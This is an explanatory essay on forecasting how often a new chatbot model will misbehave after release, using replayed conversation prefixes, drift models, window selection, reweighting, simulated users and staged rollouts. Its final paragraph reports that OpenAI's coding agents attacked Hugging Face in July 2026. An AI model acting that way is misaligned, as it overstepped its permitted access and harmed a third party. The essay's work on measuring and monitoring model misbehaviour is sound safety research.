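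In the main test, Jones and colleagues used artificial requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and extrapolated from 100–1,000 prompts to 10,000–90,000. Their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude). In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which measured p by sampling many replies to each prompt, the average error was about 1.5×. A 50-fold error would be much larger than the effect of any sampling window in OpenAI's study, but a 1.5× error would not.

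These forecasts cover a larger number of prompts, but do not account for changes in prompts over time. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the prompts after release come from the same distribution, and they note that using beta test data does not remove this limitation. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but expect some users to adapt their attacks to the new model. If the sample contains no tax questions, its most extreme prompts cannot show how the model will behave during the filing season.

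The extrapolation itself also warrants caution. Jones and colleagues fit their line to only the ten highest values, so the result can change considerably from one set of prompts to another. Zhou (2026) argues in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that a related estimate can produce false positives. The checks Zhou proposes include whether the estimate stays stable when the cutoff for extreme values changes.

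Other methods study rare failures with artificial prompts instead of real conversations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts and move step by step towards those that cause the most severe behaviour. If a tenth of the prompts tested at each of three steps pass that step's cutoff, the overall probability is one in 1,000. The method can estimate the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these probabilities as rates in deployment, because the prompts don't come from users.

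Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling would not be enough if a new model's abilities created risks that old prefixes did not bring out. To find those risks, developers still need tests written for the new abilities and people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

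## How long the window should be

For misbehaviours common enough to count in an ordinary sample, a short window can still provide a large sample. Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 conversations from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, so a service of that size can supply 200,000 prefixes from a single week. But a short window covers fewer weeks, so anything unusual about one week affects the forecast more.

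### The noise in a large sample

If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a replay of 200,000 prefixes will produce 20 cases on average. That count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, which is a relative standard error of 22%. The table gives the same calculation for some of GPT-5.4's production rates.

| Misbehaviour | Rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in 200,000 replies | Relative standard error |
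|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 7 | 37% |
| Invented example | 10 | 20 | 22% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 78 | 11% |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 645 | 4% |

The developer needs 100 cases, and therefore a million prefixes, to bring 22% down to 10%, whether the prefixes come from one week or from 14.

The rate measured after release is noisy too. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies contains about 70 cases, which gives a standard error of 12%. The two errors combine to 25%, so even a perfect forecasting method would be wrong by a factor of 1.19 or more about half the time.

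The error bars that Williams and colleagues put on their rates account only for this kind of noise. If the sampled week was unusual, drawing more prefixes from it would only give a more precise estimate of an unusual rate. Guarding against that requires data from other weeks.

### A model of drift

A simple model shows how many weeks to average. It uses the natural logarithm of the rate, because errors that are ratios become differences on that scale. Let y_t be the log of the candidate model's misbehaviour rate on the prefixes of week t, and suppose that

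y_t = x_t + e_t and x_t = x_{t−1} + d_t.

Here x_t is an underlying level, the weekly steps d_t are persistent drift with variance q, and the e_t are temporary variation with variance s. The d_t and e_t all have mean zero and are independent of each other.

The developer averages the last w weeks and uses the result to forecast the week that comes h weeks after the last one sampled, so h = 1 means the very next week. Three things contribute to the expected squared error:

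- The level drifts for h weeks after sampling stops, which adds hq.
- Passing variation adds s for the target week and s/w for the average of the sampled weeks.
- The sampled weeks are already partly out of date. The average misses the latest drift step in all but one of its weeks, and the earliest step in only one. The steps therefore enter the error with weights (w−1)/w down to 1/w, which adds q(w−1)(2w−1)/(6w).

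The total is

hq + s(1 + 1/w) + q(w−1)(2w−1)/(6w).

A longer window makes s/w smaller and the last term larger. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best length:

w = √(3s/q + ½).

Suppose s is 0.04, so a typical week's rate is about 20% above or below the underlying level. With fast drift, q = 0.01, the level moves by about 10% in a typical week and by a factor of about two in a typical year, and the best window is 3.5 weeks. With slow drift, q = 0.0004, the level moves by about 2% a week and 15% a year, and the best window is 17 weeks. These values of q and s are illustrations and do not come from production data.

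| Window in weeks | Expected squared error, fast drift | Fast drift, after a six-week gap | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.129 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| 17 | 0.104 | 0.164 | 0.045 |
| 52 | 0.219 | 0.279 | 0.048 |

With fast drift, a window four times too long makes a typical forecast only slightly worse. After taking the square root and converting back to a factor, the error is about 1.30× at the best length (from 0.069) and about 1.38× at four times that length (from 0.104). Most of the error at the best length comes from temporary variation in the target week, which no window can remove.

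A developer who doesn't know whether drift is slow or fast could choose a six-week window, which is within about 0.003 of the best result in both cases. A 17-week window is best with slow drift but is 0.035 worse than the best result with fast drift.

The table leaves out sampling noise. If the developer replays a fixed number of prefixes, this noise adds roughly the same amount for any window length, so it doesn't change the best length. It matters for a smaller service with only, say, 50,000 usable prefixes a week. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, that is five cases a week, and the noise adds about 1/5 to the variance of each week's log rate. Using 0.24 for s in the formula raises the best window for fast drift from 3.5 weeks to 8.5.

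### The cost of a gap

The best window length does not depend on h. A gap between the last sampled week and the target adds q for every week it lasts, and the developer can't offset this by choosing a different window length.

With fast drift, a six-week gap between the sample and the target adds 0.06 to the expected squared error, while lengthening the window from four weeks to 17 adds 0.035. A 17-week sample that ends just before the target therefore has a lower expected squared error (0.104) than a four-week sample that ends six weeks earlier (0.129).

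The GPT-5.4 forecast had a gap of almost this size. Sampling until the day before the release would have shortened the gap by 32 days, or 4.6 weeks, which would have improved the forecast by 0.046 with fast drift. Also with fast drift, shortening the sampling window from seven and a half weeks to four would have improved it by only about 0.007. With slow drift, later sampling would have improved the forecast by 0.002, but the shorter window would have made it worse by 0.004.

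### Giving recent weeks more weight

A flat window counts its oldest week as fully as its newest and ignores the week before that altogether. In the drift model, the best forecast instead uses every past week, with weights that decline exponentially:

K [y_t + (1−K) y_{t−1} + (1−K)² y_{t−2} + …].

The economist Milton Friedman had used this scheme as a plausible description of how people predict their income. In 1960 John Muth showed that it is the best possible forecast when the data follow a random walk with added noise, which is the drift model above. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an online economics lecture, derives the result with the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as new readings arrive.

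Each week the developer has an old estimate of the level and a new reading. Drift has made the old estimate less accurate, while the new reading contains passing variation. If P is the variance of the old estimate's error, the best compromise moves the estimate a fraction K = P/(P + s) of the way towards the new reading. After enough weeks, the uncertainty that each reading removes equals the q that drift adds, and P settles at

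P = [q + √(q² + 4qs)]/2.

From then on K is constant. Every update multiplies the weight of all earlier readings by 1−K, so the weights decline exponentially. In QuantEcon's example, q is 1 and s is 25, so K is 0.18.

For the fast-drift case above, K is 0.39, so the latest week gets 39% of the weight. The week before it gets 24%, and the week before that gets 15%. The last four weeks together get 86%. For slow drift, K is 0.095, and a reading's weight halves about every seven weeks.

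The improvement over a well-chosen flat window is small. For a forecast one week ahead, the expected squared error falls from 0.069 to 0.066 with fast drift and from 0.0448 to 0.0442 with slow drift. To apply the weights, the developer can draw 39% of the prefixes from the latest week, 24% from the week before, and so on. Sampling this way averages the rates rather than their logarithms, but with weekly variation of 20% the two averages differ by only about 2%.

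The same weights are best for forecasting any future week. In this model the level is as likely to rise as to fall, so the best estimate of next week's level is also the best estimate for a week two months away, though the later forecast is less certain.

### Trends and seasons

That symmetry disappears if the rate has a trend. Suppose the log rate falls by b every week. The average log rate over the last w weeks equals the log rate at the middle of the window, so as a forecast for h weeks ahead it is too high by b[h + (w−1)/2]. Unlike the error from drift, this error always has the same sign.

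If a misbehaviour occurred only in conversations where ChatGPT users ask for technical help, the fall in such requests would reduce its rate by 1.7% a week. With s = 0.04 and no other drift, the best window for forecasting the next week is about six weeks. After a six-week gap, it is about four weeks, because the gap adds to the bias from the window. If the trend is well established, the developer could extrapolate it and keep the longer window, but the forecast would be wrong if the trend stopped.

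*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) covers how to choose a window when forecasting smoothly changing quantities several periods ahead. According to the paper, earlier methods for choosing a window considered only the next period. Its procedure first tests for change and uses the full history if it finds none. Otherwise, it fits a straight line through recent data to estimate the current value, then picks the window whose forecast is closest to the one implied by that estimate.

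They also prove that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record, so a record eight times as long needs a window four times as long. This result assumes that the same curve is stretched over more periods, so it changes more slowly in each period. It doesn't mean that a developer who finds another year of old logs should lengthen the window.

A seasonal cycle also adds a bias, equal to the difference between the season's effect in the target week and its average effect over the window. In the earlier example, the season moves the rate by up to 20% either way. Averaged over all possible release dates, this adds about 0.005 to the expected squared error of a four-week window and 0.019 to that of a 14-week window. The added error shortens the best window from 17 weeks to five or six in the slow-drift case, but only from 3.5 weeks to about three in the fast-drift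 case, where the best window is already short.

A developer who knew the seasonal pattern could subtract it and go back to the longer window. But learning the pattern takes several years of comparable traffic, which no current chatbot model has.

### Sudden changes

Some changes happen in a single day, such as a new rule for routing sensitive conversations. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it is often better to keep some data from before such a change. Older data bias the forecast but also reduce its variance, and if the change was small, the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

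The simplest case has no drift. Suppose the log rate jumped by an amount b, and v weeks have passed since. Using only those weeks gives an error variance of s/v from the sample. Adding one week from before the jump gives b²/(v+1)² + s/(v+1), which is smaller if

b² < s(1 + 1/v).

With s = 0.04 and two weeks of data since the jump, adding a week from before the jump helps if the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.28. After a jump of 15%, the best window would contain two weeks from before the jump and two from after. After a jump of 50%, it would contain only the two weeks since the jump.

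Pesaran and Timmermann prove more general versions for regression models. Data from before a break are more useful when the break is small or recent, and when the data became noisier afterwards. Their results assume no further break during the forecast period, but a model release often brings one, such as the router change that came with GPT-5.2.

Forecasters often don't know when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compare several ways to handle this in simulations with 100 to 200 observations. One method estimates the date of the break and uses only later data. Another tests how well different windows forecast the most recent part of the record and keeps the best one. A third averages the forecasts from many windows without trying to locate the break.

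No method was best in every case. When there was no break, using all the data was best, though averaging over windows was only two or three percent worse. Averaging did particularly well after one type of small break, which the tests had trouble locating, while estimating the break's date worked better after large breaks. Trying to calculate the ideal amount of old data to keep was generally slightly worse than discarding it all, because the calculation relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size.

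An AI developer usually knows when it made a change. Pesaran and Timmermann find that knowing the date of a change can improve a forecast considerably, even if the size of the change is unknown. The developer can also estimate the size by replaying the candidate model on prefixes from before and after the change.

A second break can reverse the first. For example, when users return from the Christmas holidays, traffic may resemble early December more than the last week of the year. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that early data can be more useful than recent data after such a reversal. If a developer forecasting January uses a single unbroken window that reaches back to early December, it will include the holidays too, but the developer can exclude them.

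*Optimal forecasts in the presence of structural breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) shows that if change is continuous, the best weights for past observations decline exponentially. If change comes in jumps, all observations between two jumps should have the same weight, and the weights should differ only between such periods. The paper also proposes more cautious weights for forecasters who are unsure when the jumps happened.

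### Letting the data choose

Some statistical methods choose the window from the data without assuming a rate of drift. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) estimate a model's performance in the current period by averaging its results over the last k periods. For misbehaviour, each result would be 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other.

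For every possible k, the method calculates two numbers. The first is a margin for sampling noise,

ψ(k) = v √(2L/n) + 8L/(3(n−1)),

where n is the number of replies in the window, v is the standard deviation of the results, and L is a logarithm that grows as the developer demands more confidence. The second estimates the bias from old data. It compares the window's average with the average of every shorter window, and subtracts both windows' noise margins from the difference. The largest excess is the bias estimate, or zero if no difference exceeds the margins. The method then picks the k with the smallest sum of noise margin and estimated bias.

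Suppose a developer replays 200,000 prefixes from each of the last 14 weeks. A misbehaviour occurred in 300 of every 100,000 replies until four weeks ago, when it doubled to 600. With a 10% allowance for the guarantee to fail, and ignoring chance differences between weeks, the calculation gives:

| Weeks in window | Average rate per 100,000 | Noise margin | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
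| 1 | 600 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| 4 | 600 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 5 | 540 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| 6 | 500 | 25 | 41 | 66 |
| 14 | 386 | 14 | 166 | 180 |

The method gives a five-week window, and its estimate of 540 is 10% below the current rate. The window includes one week from before the change because that week shifts the average by an amount still within the noise margins.

Han and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the error is at most a modest multiple of the best bound on noise plus bias achievable if the true pattern of change were known in advance. The multiple includes a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of periods. The proof compares the chosen window with the ideal one. If the chosen window is longer, the bias estimate has already limited how far the two windows' averages can differ. If it is shorter, it contains no more old data than the ideal window, so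 its bias bound can't be larger.

The theorem requires each result to fall within a fixed range, which it does because a reply is either flagged or not. It also requires the replies to be independent, both within a period and between periods. Several prefixes from the same user, or many about the same news event, would violate this and make the noise margins too small.

For rare misbehaviours, the margins are very wide. If the rate in the example had doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the margin for the latest week alone would be about 21 per 100,000, which is more than the new rate. Whenever in the 14 weeks the change occurred, the method would detect no bias in any window and would use all 14 weeks.

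Han and colleagues tested a related adaptive method for choosing between prediction models, using less cautious margins than the theorem requires. One task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning. This share drifted slowly, and the adaptive method's average error was 2.4 thousandths, compared with 6.7 for a fixed one-week window and 1.7 for a fixed 64-week window. The other task was to predict apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly. The adaptive method's error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for a four-month window and 0.095 for the longest window. On these real data, the adaptive method never beat the best fixed window, but it avoided the worst ones without anyone having to identify them in advance.

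Similar methods differ mainly in how they search for the window. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start with the latest observation and keep doubling the window until the average over the doubled window differs too much from the average over the current window. They prove a comparable guarantee, also for independent observations. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses the longest window that shows no significant difference from any shorter one.

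All these guarantees apply to the present, but a developer needs a forecast for the weeks after a release. An adaptive window can drop old prefixes that no longer resemble current traffic, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by a gap or account for changes that come with the launch.

Estimating the current rate also makes forecasts worse when a change is temporary. Suppose the developer replays two million prefixes a week, and the rate is 300 per 100,000 in every week except the last, when it is 360. The noise margins are now small enough for Han and colleagues' method to detect the rise, so it keeps only the last two weeks and estimates 330. That is a better forecast than the 14-week average of 304 if the rise lasts, but a worse one if the rate returns to 300. More data helps the method detect an unusual week, but doesn't help it predict whether the next week will be unusual too.

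### Estimating the drift

Comparing weeks that are different distances apart, as suggested earlier, would also give estimates of q and s. In the drift model, the squared difference between the log rates of two weeks m weeks apart averages

2s + mq,

plus sampling noise. Neighbouring weeks reveal 2s + q and weeks six apart reveal 2s + 6q, so together they determine both quantities.

A single deployment is too short for this to work well. With s = 0.04, the average squared difference between neighbouring weeks is 0.090 with fast drift and 0.080 with slow drift. Fourteen weeks of logs give only 13 such differences, so their average has a standard error of roughly 40% or more. Fast and slow drift are easier to tell apart using weeks six apart, where the averages are 0.140 and 0.082, but there are only eight such pairs, and they span many of the same weeks. Combining all 20 categories would help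 if they shared the same q and s, but the rate of extremism may follow the news while the rate of fabricated facts barely changes.

The developer could test window lengths directly, without the statistical model, by treating an earlier week as the target and forecasting it from the data before it. With 14 weeks of logs, a four-week window allows nine trial forecasts of a week two weeks ahead, and a ten-week window allows only three. Most of these trials share data, and none includes the launch of a new model.

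Real launches are even scarcer. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for three, and if two windows were equally good, the shorter one would do better on all three by chance one time in eight. The study's 60 pairs of category and release aren't 60 independent tests, because every category in a release shares the same weeks of traffic and changes to the product. A developer who tuned the window on these three launches could easily fit it to the effects of one Christmas and one change in routing.

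## Ways to reduce the error

After choosing a sampling window, a developer can still reduce the error by refreshing the sample shortly before release, reweighting old conversations to match current use, or adding conversations that anticipate new features. It can also release the model to a few users first and measure the rate of misbehavior directly. Developers have published almost no tests of these methods on chatbot traffic, so the case for most of them rests on arithmetic.

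### Refreshing the sample before release

Replaying and grading 200,000 prefixes takes time, and a forecast that arrives on launch day comes too late to fix anything. By forecasting twice, the developer can have both an early warning and a recent sample:

1. Several weeks before release, replay the main sample, look for new misbehaviours and settle the grading prompts.
2. A few days before release, draw new prefixes from the latest traffic and replay the final version of the candidate on them.
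3. In the same run, replay some of the old prefixes again.
4. Compare the rates on the old and new prefixes, and update the forecast by a rule chosen in advance.

When a developer refreshes its production data, replaying the old prefixes again helps show whether a change in the forecast came from the traffic or from the software or candidate model. OpenAI's forecast of sexual content for GPT-5.4 roughly doubled when the team revised its replay. If a similar jump followed a refresh, the developer would need the repeated prefixes to tell whether user traffic had changed. Setting the rule for choosing between forecasts in advance stops the developer from keeping whichever one looks better.

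A small refresh can detect only large changes. The table uses the 90% limit for chance differences given in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card and applies it to a main sample of 200,000 prefixes. Chance could easily explain any difference smaller than the factor shown.

| Misbehaviour rate per 100,000 | Refresh of 50,000 prefixes | Refresh of 200,000 prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| 300 | 1.2× | 1.1× |

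Refreshing the sample shortens the gap between it and the target window, but doesn't account for changes that come with the release, and the new prefixes still contain the old model's replies. The last few days before a launch may also be unusual, so the developer should normally combine data from those days with data from earlier weeks.

In its announcement of the study, OpenAI cites weekly production rates in recommending the most recent data available. The study also charts GPT-5.2 forecasts from older and newer prefixes, but those prefixes came from different models' deployments. If OpenAI still has the logs, it could run a cleaner test for GPT-5.4 by replaying the model on GPT-5.2 conversations from February 2026. It could then compare the results with the forecasts it already has from the December and January conversations.

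### Forecasting from each week separately

The developer can also use the replayed replies to check whether traffic is drifting. Williams and colleagues date each conversation by its last user message, so they could sort their existing replays by week without generating more.

When prefixes are split by week, every week gets the same candidate model, system prompt and grader, so a change to the production system prompt can't create a false trend except through the old model's replies in the prefixes. The developer can check for this by repeating the calculation on opening messages alone.

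Live tools can also introduce error because web searches return different pages as a news story ages, so older prefixes may look safer or riskier for that reason alone. In their test on coding sessions, Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model imitate the tools and showing it the original conversation. If the candidate made the same tool call as the old model, it could get the same result. This helps less when the candidate acts very differently from the old model.

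Spreading 200,000 prefixes evenly over 14 weeks leaves only about 14,300 per week. A misbehaviour that occurs in 300 of every 100,000 replies would then produce about 43 cases a week, and a steady trend would be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level only if the rate changed by a factor of about 1.3 between the first week and the last. At 18 per 100,000, there would be two or three cases a week, and the rate would have to change by a factor of about 2.9. A developer who tests 20 categories this way should also expect about one false trend.

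For common misbehaviours, the spread between weeks gives a more realistic range for the forecast. In this invented example, the developer replays 50,000 prefixes from each of six weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies | 120 | 150 | 135 | 180 | 125 | 165 |
| Rate per 100,000 | 240 | 300 | 270 | 360 | 250 | 330 |

The overall rate is 292 per 100,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the 90% range is 276 to 308, but five of the six weekly rates fall outside it. The logarithms of the weekly rates have a variance of 0.025, of which 0.007 comes from sampling error and 0.018 from real variation between weeks. The 90% range for a later week widens to about 210 to 390 when it includes this variation and the uncertainty of estimating it from only six weeks.

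Even this range assumes the later week resembles the sampled ones. It will be too narrow if the rate is rising steadily or if the launch changes what users ask. Williams and colleagues chart weekly rates for production but not for replayed replies, so their study doesn't show how well such ranges would have worked.

### Combining a recent mix with older rates

A long history contains more examples of each kind of conversation, while the latest traffic shows how common each kind is now. A developer can combine the two:

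r = Σ p_k(recent) m_k(history).

Here p_k(recent) is the share of recent prefixes that belong to kind k, and m_k(history) is the candidate's misbehaviour rate on older prefixes of that kind. The developer replays the older prefixes and grades the replies as usual. The developer only needs to sort the recent prefixes into kinds, which takes much less work.

The earlier role-play example had misbehaviour rates of 5 per 100,000 in ordinary chats and 1,000 in role-play, and a forecast of 24.9. If role-play makes up 4% of the latest traffic, instead of the 2% in the long sample, the combined forecast is

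0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 44.8,

which is the actual rate. The correction can only include growth that has happened by the time of the forecast. If role-play had reached 3% by then, the combined forecast would be 34.9, still too low by a factor of 1.3.

The method is most useful when recent conversations are scarce. Suppose a smaller service has only 20,000 recent prefixes. Replaying those alone would produce about nine flagged replies, giving a relative standard error of 33%. A combined forecast could also use the roughly 50 flagged replies from 200,000 older prefixes, which would reduce the error to about 15%. A service as large as ChatGPT has less to gain because it has plenty of recent prefixes.

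*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives two conditions for this type of correction. The older data must include every kind of case found in the current population, and within each kind, the relationship between inputs and outcomes must stay the same.

The second condition fails if users start having riskier conversations of the same kind. Suppose half of the role-play in the long sample is adventure stories, with a misbehaviour rate of 500 per 100,000, and half is horror, with a rate of 1,500. If horror grows to three-quarters of role-play, the overall role-play rate rises from 1,000 to 1,250. The actual rate across all conversations is then 54.8, but the combined forecast is still 44.8. Treating horror as a separate kind would fix this, although each kind would then contain fewer flagged replies.

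If the history lacks a kind of conversation, as WildChat largely lacks conversations involving tools, there is no older rate to use. The developer has to replay recent conversations of that kind instead.

Sorting errors weaken the correction. Suppose the software recognises all role-play but also mislabels 1% of ordinary chats as role-play. The apparent share of role-play then rises from 3.0% to 5.0%, a smaller proportional increase than the real one. The misbehaviour rate in conversations labelled as role-play falls to 673 per 100,000, because many of them are ordinary chats, in which the model misbehaves less often. The combined forecast becomes 38.1, which removes only about two-thirds of the error.

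OpenAI could reweight WildChat conversations to match the current mix in ChatGPT, then see how far the average error falls from 2.44× towards the 1.75× it achieved with its own traffic. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Sheahan and Carroll report trying this.

### Weighting individual prefixes

Importance weighting extends the same idea from kinds of conversation to individual prefixes. Each older prefix h gets a weight w(h), equal to its frequency in recent traffic divided by its frequency in the history. The forecast from n replies is

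(1/n) Σ w(hᵢ) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other. If the weights depend only on the kind of conversation, this gives the same answer as the combined forecast. In the role-play example, each role-play prefix has a weight of 2 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.98.

The weights can also reflect a prefix's length, its language or the tools it involves. Long prefixes rarely recur, so the developer can't set their weights by counting how often each one appears. It can instead train a classifier to tell recent prefixes from older ones, using equal numbers of both. If the classifier gives a prefix a 75% chance of being recent, its weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

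Covariate shift is a change in inputs that leaves their relationship to outcomes unchanged. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a common way to handle it is to weight older observations by this ratio, a method Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced in 2000. The paper also notes that the weights can make estimates unstable in finite samples.

The usual measure of this instability is the effective sample size,

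(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of prefixes if all the weights are the same, and falls as the weights become more uneven. In the role-play example, 4,000 prefixes have a weight of 2 and 196,000 have a weight of 0.98, so the correction reduces the effective sample size by only 2%, from 200,000 to about 196,000.

The loss is much greater if a kind of conversation grows from 0.1% to 5% of traffic. Each of the 200 older examples then has a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 200,000 to about 59,000. One flagged reply among those 200 examples would add 25 per 100,000 to the forecast. For rare misbehaviours, the developer should therefore also apply the formula to the flagged replies alone to get the effective number of cases.

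One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With a power of one-half, and after dividing by the average weight, the role-play forecast would be 33.2, which is closer to the true 44.8 than the uncorrected 24.9. It would also depend less on a few heavily weighted prefixes than a fully corrected forecast would.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a test of weighting on census income data, in groups with different age distributions. The largest weights were 4.7 in one sample and 3.5 in another, and the effective sample sizes were 74% and 79% of the originals. In the first sample, the largest difference from the target population on any feature was 0.56 standard deviations before weighting and 0.16 after, and the paper treats the remaining difference as a limitation. A developer could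 check its prefixes the same way by comparing the weighted history with recent traffic on length, language and tool use.

*OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models with existing data, reports a simulation in which methods that relied on ratios of probabilities performed poorly when two distributions barely overlapped. The paper's own method, which matches texts by numerical representations of their meaning, had the lowest error as the distributions moved further apart. The ratio methods failed because they weighted replies, which a deployment simulation doesn't need to do because the candidate model writes its own. But weights based on the full text of long conversations could fail for the same reason, so weighting by a few broad features is probably safer.

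### Adding prefixes for new uses

Reweighting can't help with a tool that doesn't exist yet. If the developer knows that a tool will launch with the model, it can collect prefixes from employees or outside testers who already have access, or have another language model play the users. Replaying the candidate on these prefixes gives a misbehaviour rate for the new use, m_new. The developer then has to guess ν, the share of traffic that the new use will make up, and the forecast becomes

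(1 − ν) r + ν m_new.

Here r is the forecast from existing traffic. Suppose that r is 24.9 per 100,000, and that the developer is unsure about both of the other numbers:

| Share of traffic from the new use | Forecast if its misbehaviour rate is 300 per 100,000 | Forecast if its misbehaviour rate is 1,000 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26.3 | 29.8 |
| 3% | 33.2 | 54.2 |

The highest forecast is twice the lowest. The developer can keep such guesses from obscuring the evidence from real conversations by publishing r separately and checking it on existing uses after release.

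The share is hard to guess because users decide how popular a feature becomes and may use it for something its designers never considered. Early testers are a limited guide. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, but partners a company selects may use a model very differently from the public.

Simulated users may not write like real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) examined this by comparing 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries at the digital bank Nubank.

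The simulation put five of the six possible pairs of versions in the right order by failure rate. Random guessing would do at least as well one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Simulated customers also wrote far more than real customers, who used 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, compared with 22% in the simulation. A simpler simulator, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customers, ranked the best version last.

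These results provide little evidence about rare misbehaviour, because the failures were common. For the worst version, the simulated failure score was 0.556 and the real one was 0.437. The team had also set up the simulator using real conversations with the same agent, which a developer wouldn't have for a new tool.

Alcobaça and colleagues then used simulation to choose between versions of a new agent with a wider range of tasks. In simulation, the chosen version unnecessarily transferred customers to human staff in 16.0% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers resolved without asking for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the older card-delivery agent. The live test did not compare versions of the new agent, so it doesn't show whether the version chosen using simulation was the best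 one.

A new tool's replies are also hard to imitate. In OpenAI's coding test, a judge model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read access to live services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A tool that hasn't launched has no original conversations that use it and few past results, so its simulation would probably be less realistic.

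No published study has tested whether added prefixes improve a forecast of misbehaviour rates. The closest practice is at OpenAI, which uses its employees' sessions with nearly finished models.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the candidate model to a small share of users and grades its replies before deciding whether to release it more widely. The replies come from the live system, so they contain no environment error. Users can react to the new model, and the earlier replies in their conversations are mostly its own, which removes most of the mismatch that affects a replay.

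Some users have already received bad replies by the time the developer has this estimate, so it is not a forecast made before release. For a relative standard error of 20%, the developer needs about 25 cases of real misbehaviour. No user would receive those replies in a replay, so the developer may prefer a replay for severe harms, even though its forecast is less accurate.

The first users also have to resemble later ones. If the developer invites volunteers or starts with paying customers, the early rate may be wrong for everyone else. Suppose the model misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 replies to subscribers and 10 of every 100,000 to free users. If 80% of the early traffic comes from subscribers, the measured rate is 34 per 100,000. If subscribers later make up only 30% of traffic, the rate falls to 19. The developer can get 19 from the early data by reweighting the two groups, provided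 that the free users in the first stage behave like free users in general.

Starting in one country or city could be worse. Seegmiller and Preum compared English messages to WildChat from nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo. Messages from different places had an average MAUVE similarity score of 0.05, compared with 0.54 for messages from different periods. A few heavy users in each place may account for part of this difference. Choosing users at random from the whole population avoids the problem.

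Even if the first users are selected at random, the estimate depends on when they are measured. A three-day first stage would capture only users' early rush to experiment with the model. Williams and colleagues excluded this period by measuring GPT-5.4 from day 7 to day 21. Waiting until daily rates settle gives a better estimate but delays the full release, and traffic can still change before other users get the model.

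Companies already release models in stages, but mostly for other purposes. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI now requires a period of restricted internal use before employees can use Astra models more widely as coding agents. It added this safeguard after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Nubank uses live tests to compare customer outcomes. In one, about 8,400 sessions were enough to show that a new underlying model raised the share of cases customers resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points. A misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 sessions would appear less than once, on average, in a test of that size.
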